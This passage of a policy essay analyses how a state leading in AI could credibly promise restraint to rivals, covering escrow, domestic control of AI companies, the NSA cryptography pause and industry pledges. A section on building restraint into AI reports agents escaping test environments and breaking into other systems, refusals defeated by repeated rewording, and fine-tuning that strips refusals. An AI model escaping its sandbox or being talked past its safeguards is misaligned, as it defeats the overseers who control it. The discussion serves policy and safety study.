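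A leader strong enough to overpower a nuclear power might also take the deposit back by force. A 50 per cent chance of recovering everything would raise the minimum deposit from 50 to 100, and a 90 per cent chance would raise it to 500. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. This would make the attack harder, though perhaps not much harder for a state that could already disarm a nuclear power.

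A related idea is to leave punishment to an automatic mechanism. For example, a device might cut power to important American military data centres if it detected a disarming strike by the United States. But an adversary could try to trigger the device with false evidence, and the United States could build new data centres without one.

Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Even an automatic penalty depends on other states to apply it. The clause was also aimed at Iran, the weaker side, and the United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the agreement in 2018.

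Patell and Guest admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should. These mechanisms would matter mainly if the danger of preventive war became great enough to make drastic measures look worthwhile.

### Does doubt make reassurance easier?

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, though a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. They think real rivals will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. The United States would then need to reassure the rival only enough, and for long enough, to keep it from attacking.

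Suppose the rival sees a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get one if it is, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would then trample the rival. The combined risk is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, just below the 10 per cent at which the rival would attack. If the rival lost its doubts about the first two, the risk would rise to 30 per cent, and the United States would have to reduce the rival's suspicion of its intentions by more than two-thirds to bring the risk back below that threshold.

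This calculation also shows the weakness of the argument, because doubts about what AI can do will probably be smallest just before the leader gains its advantage. Modest measures that satisfy a rival today may therefore fail when they are needed most. A government that waited until its rival was alarmed would have little time to pass laws or negotiate an escrow agreement.

Uncertainty can also increase fear, as Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. It does harm if the rival would otherwise feel safe, though it helps when the rival would otherwise be sure of being overpowered.

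How much reassurance a rival needs depends heavily on how destructive a war would be. In the running example, suppose the rival is sure that the leader will be able to disarm it. If it expects a war today to destroy 60 per cent of the prize, it will wait as long as it thinks there is at least a 35 per cent chance that the leader will keep a promise of generous terms. If it thinks it can limit the damage to 20 per cent, it has to be about 89 per cent confident. Patell and Guest's case for restraint is therefore much stronger if rivals believe any attack would become a major war than if they think they can get away with sabotage.

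Those figures assume that the leader promises its rival 0.60 of the prize each year. Patell and Guest's version of restraint covers only the rival's survival, and the United States could respect that while taking the rival's markets and allies. Suppose the rival fully believed the promise but expected to keep just 0.20 a year. Peace would be worth 1 + 19 × 0.20 = 4.8 to the rival, less than the 5.6 it could expect from a war that destroyed 60 per cent of the prize, so it would still attack. If war would destroy 90 per cent, the rival could expect only 1.4 from fighting, and a promise of survival would be enough to prevent an attack.

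A leader could close some of this gap by making peace more rewarding. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, lists technology-sharing agreements as one way to make an attack less attractive. Patell and Guest suggest emphasising benefits that other countries would share, such as cures for diseases. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to use its new AI capabilities with visible restraint, though he thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

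The argument that restraint need only last "long enough" is more convincing if that means until the rival has secured its nuclear deterrent, rather than for as long as the leader stays ahead. But the penalty for breaking the promise would have to stay large until then, because a short-lived opportunity to attack is a strong temptation.

China might also be less worried than these calculations assume. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy the technology, believing it could put AGI to better use. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. That doubt would make them less afraid that the US government would use AGI against them, but it would make Washington's promises worth less.

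## Can a government bind the companies and AI systems that would hold its advantage?

Most of the theory on the commitment problem treats a state as a single actor that decides whether to keep its word. A rival that doubts Washington's control over American AI companies is questioning that assumption. In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI systems, and those systems might one day carry out much of an attack. A promise of restraint can hold only if the government can control the companies and someone can control the AI.

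### How a divided state can choose a war it would otherwise avoid

Powell shows in his 2006 article that divisions inside a state can lead it to fight even when the balance of power between states is not changing. In his model, two factions compete to run a state, and the one in office decides whether to accept a settlement with another country or go to war. It has to give the other faction a share λ of what the state gets, at most one half, to prevent a coup or a civil war, and it keeps the rest. It stays in office with probability r if it settles and r′ if it fights and wins. If the state loses the war, neither faction gets anything.

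Suppose the state has a 0.7 chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, like the declining state in the running example. If it acted as one, it would accept any settlement worth more than 0.56, and its rival would concede up to 0.76. Now suppose that the faction out of office gets only a fifth of what the state has. The faction in office expects to stay there with a probability of 0.4 after a settlement and 0.9 after a victory. Its expected share is then

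- 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 of whatever the state gets from a settlement
- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of whatever is left after a victory.

War is worth 0.56 × 0.74, or about 0.41, to the faction in office. For a settlement to be worth as much to the faction, it would have to give the state 0.41/0.44, or about 0.94, of the prize. The rival will concede at most 0.76, so there is a war.

Both factions would do better with peace. If the state settled for 0.76, the faction out of office could promise its opponents 0.41 and keep 0.35, more than the 0.15 it can expect from war. But its opponents know that once it took office, it would have no reason to honor that promise.

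In general, no settlement can prevent the war if

d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ] < p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ),

where p is this state's chance of winning. The right side is zero if victory does not help the faction stay in office, or if the two factions share everything equally. War therefore becomes less likely when holding office brings fewer advantages. Powell compares this with work by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate on democracies, in which leaders pass up worthwhile investments that would hurt their chances of re-election.

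The model applies most directly to governments. An administration might reject an AI agreement that would benefit the country if it thought signing would make it lose the next election. AI companies have a similar problem. They might all gain from slowing down, but the first company to do so could lose its lead, and its competitors cannot credibly promise to give that lead back.

### What the law lets Washington do

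Unlike states, companies in the same country have a government that can enforce agreements between them. The American government has three main legal tools for influencing AI companies.

| Legal tool | What the government can do | Main weakness as a way to restrain companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Choose its suppliers and set conditions in contracts | Covers only what the government buys |
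| Defense Production Act | Make companies put defence orders first, and collect information about an industry | Congress designed it to increase production, not to stop research |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad | Do not limit what a company develops at home or sells to its own government |

The government has some influence over AI companies because it is a large customer. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a company that earns most of its money elsewhere can afford to turn such a contract down.

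In 2023 President Biden used the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act also gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision, so competitors could in principle agree to develop AI more slowly without facing cartel charges.

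Export controls keep technology away from foreign rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves.) The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

These tools mostly strengthen the American military or keep technology from adversaries. A rival worried about American dominance instead wants assurance that American companies will not build certain things or will not hand them to the Pentagon. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to provide that assurance.

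China's government has much broader powers. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and since 2023 companies have generally had to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a giant financial technology company, two days before its planned listing. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public.

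Beijing could therefore carry out a promise to stop its companies more easily than Washington could. But no independent court or legislature could prevent the Chinese government from taking over a company's AI and using it. So a Chinese promise is more believable about what companies will do than about what the state will do. The reverse is true of an American promise, provided that courts and Congress can restrain a president.

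### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested that condition. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because officials were treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

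Courts ruled differently on two parallel designations, which rested on different laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

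In this dispute, Anthropic tried to limit what the government could do, and the government refused. The government has a reasonable case, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Anthropic's conditions had little to do with the survival of foreign states, so accepting them would not have done much to reassure China. But a government that rejects a supplier's limits on surveillance of its own citizens seems unlikely to accept an AI system that would refuse an order to attack a rival.

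The California ruling is more encouraging about American courts, but the constitutional protection that helped Anthropic resist the Pentagon could also help another company resist a government order to stop its research. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

### The NSA's request for a pause

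The government had more success when it asked companies to hold back. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The companies described no immediate threat to the public.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause this work. Their progress had alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem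 Post from two days after the joint statement, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. They repeated the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

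This is the best evidence from 2026 that Washington can restrain its AI companies. If Reuters is right, three fierce competitors halted promising research because an intelligence agency asked them to. But cryptography may be an unusually easy case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest is so strong, and said the government was right to make such decisions. A company also loses much less by suspending code-breaking research than by suspending work on its main products.

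The episode would do little to reassure a rival. The companies and the government kept the matter secret for months, so nobody outside could have observed the restraint. The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant findings, require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and limit what commercial users can do. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington was trying to control a new weapon rather than give it up.

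VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Such a system could hold companies back, but foreign governments could not rely on limits whose terms they did not know. It is also unclear what would happen if a company refused, since Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s, the government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and ultimately failed.

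Reliable enforcement matters more as the number of companies grows. In the earlier example, a rival attacked if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the leader would trample it. Suppose a breach by any one of three companies would be enough for the leader to do so. If the companies' chances of breaking the rules are independent, each has to be below about 3.5 per cent to prevent an attack. With ten companies, each has to be below about 1 per cent.

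### The limits that companies proposed for themselves

In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies also called for limits on their own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

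- companies must assess the risks of their models
- they must test their models and submit to audits
- outside evaluators must work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI
- companies must pace the development of the most advanced models.

He also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken in this direction. It had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

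On the same day that Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, adds that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check. It also said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this hurt its competitive position.

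OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that common rules would reduce this problem. RAND's model of an AI race supports this argument if the two players are companies instead of countries. In the version that produced a prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 20 payoff points for accelerating would make it better to proceed carefully, whatever the other side did. The US government could impose such a fine on American companies, though nobody could impose one on states in that position.

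In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but he does not want to leave the remedy to the competitors. A general slowdown could also help the leading company stay ahead, which gives outsiders some reason to question its motives.

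These pledges show companies willing to accept limits the government has not yet imposed. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps like his embedded evaluators, but advocacy is much weaker than a law. A company that has delayed one model can train the next one faster. The money it loses to the delay is a sunk cost, and an ambitious company might also accept that loss to keep regulators and rivals calm.

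The pledges also concern accidents and misuse, and neither company promises that the United States will leave its rivals alone. Amodei wants cooperation with China on safety, but he also wants to keep export controls and to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. This probably looks to Beijing like a plan to slow down without giving up the lead.

A slower pace could still reduce the danger of war, whatever the companies intend, because it would give a rival more time to protect its nuclear weapons or catch up. Embedded evaluators could also help show how fast American AI was improving, if a rival trusted them and the companies let them publish their findings.

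### Do rivals distinguish companies from the state?

Patell and Guest consider the objection that proposals for American restraint focus on the government, although companies are building the AI. They reply that the government can buy what it needs from the companies and may become more closely involved with them. Even if it does neither, rivals may believe that it is closely linked to the companies. They cite research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's achievement as a sign of American state power.

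If rivals think this way, whether a company or the Pentagon has the best AI matters less to whether they attack, but it still matters a great deal to whether they believe a promise. Rivals would blame Washington for everything its companies built, including things it could not have stopped. A rival that overestimated the government's control might also read a company's refusal to slow down as proof that the government was insincere.

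The events of 2026 give rivals evidence for both views. The NSA's influence over cryptography research suggests that the government has close control, while the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that companies have real independence. A suspicious rival could dismiss the fight as staged, or conclude that the Pentagon would punish any company that tried to restrain it.

Private ownership also makes reassurance harder. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential when its rival is insecure. He adds that the American government has little control over this, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment. Companies could also resist costly measures to make their data centres harder to attack. Deliberately leaving American AI vulnerable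 to reassure China would be politically difficult because private companies own most of it.

### Writing restraint into AI systems

A government that controlled its companies could try to build the restraint into the AI itself. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee, meaning an action now that makes it extremely difficult or impossible for the United States to trample a rival later. The costly signals they discuss, such as assets in escrow, only make trampling a rival expensive. A rival that was sure of a foreclosure guarantee would not need to know American intentions.

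The guarantee could limit what AI systems are able to do or what they are willing to do. In the first case, developers would remove dangerous abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. This would take deliberate effort, because such abilities may emerge without being intended as systems become more generally capable. In the second case, the systems would keep these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, even if the American government ordered them to.

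Refusal of this kind could begin with a model specification, a document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave and is used to guide training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the specification. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the United Nations Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China.

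Even a rule that officials could easily remove might be somewhat useful as a signal, and the government could make removal harder. Patell and Guest propose a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes the rule, and strict limits on who can use a model without it. An official who wanted to use AI for an attack would then have to involve more people, some of whom might object or tell Congress.

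Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out a major attack, and some of those people might refuse. If AI systems did the work instead, that check on leaders would disappear unless the systems could refuse too.

The most basic obstacle is that nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Users have often got models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Suppose a model refuses 99.9 per cent of requests for help with a disarming strike. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of getting help at least once. A real strike would require far more than one answer, but a government that owned the model could take its time and reuse whatever wording worked.

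AI systems have also exceeded limits without anyone asking them to. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. Nobody was using these agents against a foreign state, so the cases are only indirect evidence about whether a sovereignty rule would work. But if developers cannot always keep an agent inside a test environment, a rival has little reason to believe they can guarantee an agent's behaviour in a war. A government might also be unable to tell whether an intrusion by a foreign AI agent was an accident or an attack.

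Even a model that refused every prohibited request would not bind the people who hold its weights. They can train it further, and research has shown that this can remove refusals cheaply. The rule might therefore stop an ordinary user but not the government it was meant to restrain. The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic adds a legal problem. If a developer's influence over its model counts as a security risk, the Pentagon has grounds to reject a model trained to refuse its orders.

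The United States would also have to prove to outsiders that the guarantee was real. Patell and Guest divide this into two claims. The first is that the AI systems a rival knows about would not help with an attack, and that nobody has altered them since the last inspection. The second is that there are no powerful systems the rival does not know about. Proving the second might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States to rule out secret data centres. The technology for checking the first is at an early stage. Inspections could also reveal how to build better AI, which is a version of the monitoring problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

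Other inventions could undermine the guarantee. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries in materials or robotics that human engineers could turn into weapons. To prevent this, developers would have to stop AI from helping with much useful science, which few governments would accept.

AI systems also help build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. If the guarantee has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each new generation, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. To keep the risk of failure over ten generations below 10 per cent, developers would need to raise the chance of survival to about 99 per cent per generation. With AI research speeding up, ten generations might not take long.

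A guarantee that nobody could remove would create new dangers. Patell and Guest point out that the ability to change an AI system's goals is widely considered necessary for correcting mistakes, and that a method for making a good principle permanent could also make a bad one permanent. Making American AI impossible to change, as a rival wants, would therefore prevent the engineers responsible for its safety from correcting it.

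Limits on hardware or weapons might avoid some of these problems. Researchers have proposed mechanisms built into AI chips that would enforce agreed limits on what the chips can do, but the technology might take several years to develop. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. These are weapons that can fire only when their sensors detect an attack, so their owner cannot use them to strike first. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, which suggests that reliable locks are possible, but those locks do not stop the state that owns the weapons from firing them. Active shields would also leave the state free to use any other weapons it had.

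### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose that companies take part in international agreements themselves. They think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and occur throughout the economy. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to check compliance with limits on AI models, they would probably need to see algorithms and training data that are valuable to both companies and armed forces.

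Research that finds a weakness in encryption lets companies repair it and spies exploit it. In the cryptography dispute, the companies presented their work as a service to defenders, while the NSA worried about what China could do with it. An inspector watching the research could not have told which purpose it would serve.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise, rather than trying to limit AI as such. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry watermarks that others could verify, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Each side could then see more of what the other was deploying, and would find it harder to disguise a weapon as a civilian product.

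They argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join. Members could charge governments higher prices, avoid exclusion from valuable markets and receive public help with the cost of compliance. These benefits would also give members a reason to keep to the rules. If membership brings a company an extra $2 billion a year and it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today (δ = 0.9), losing that income from next year on costs it 9 × $2 billion = $18 billion, so it will not cheat for a smaller gain.

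A company's promise may be easier to believe than a state's, because a company still needs customers, suppliers and staff and has to obey the law where it operates, while a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone's cooperation. The company's promise would be less credible if its own government ordered it to cheat, because that government could harm it more than the cartel could. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives other companies reason to take that threat seriously.

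The proposal also rests on two assumptions about the race. First, Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because companies lead the research and have strong economic reasons to publicise it. The months of secrecy over cryptography weaken this assumption, at least for discoveries that interest an intelligence agency. Second, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, so neither gains a decisive lead. A cartel might help keep a close race stable, but it would not limit how powerful the leader's AI became, and a country that expected to pull far ahead would have less reason to join.
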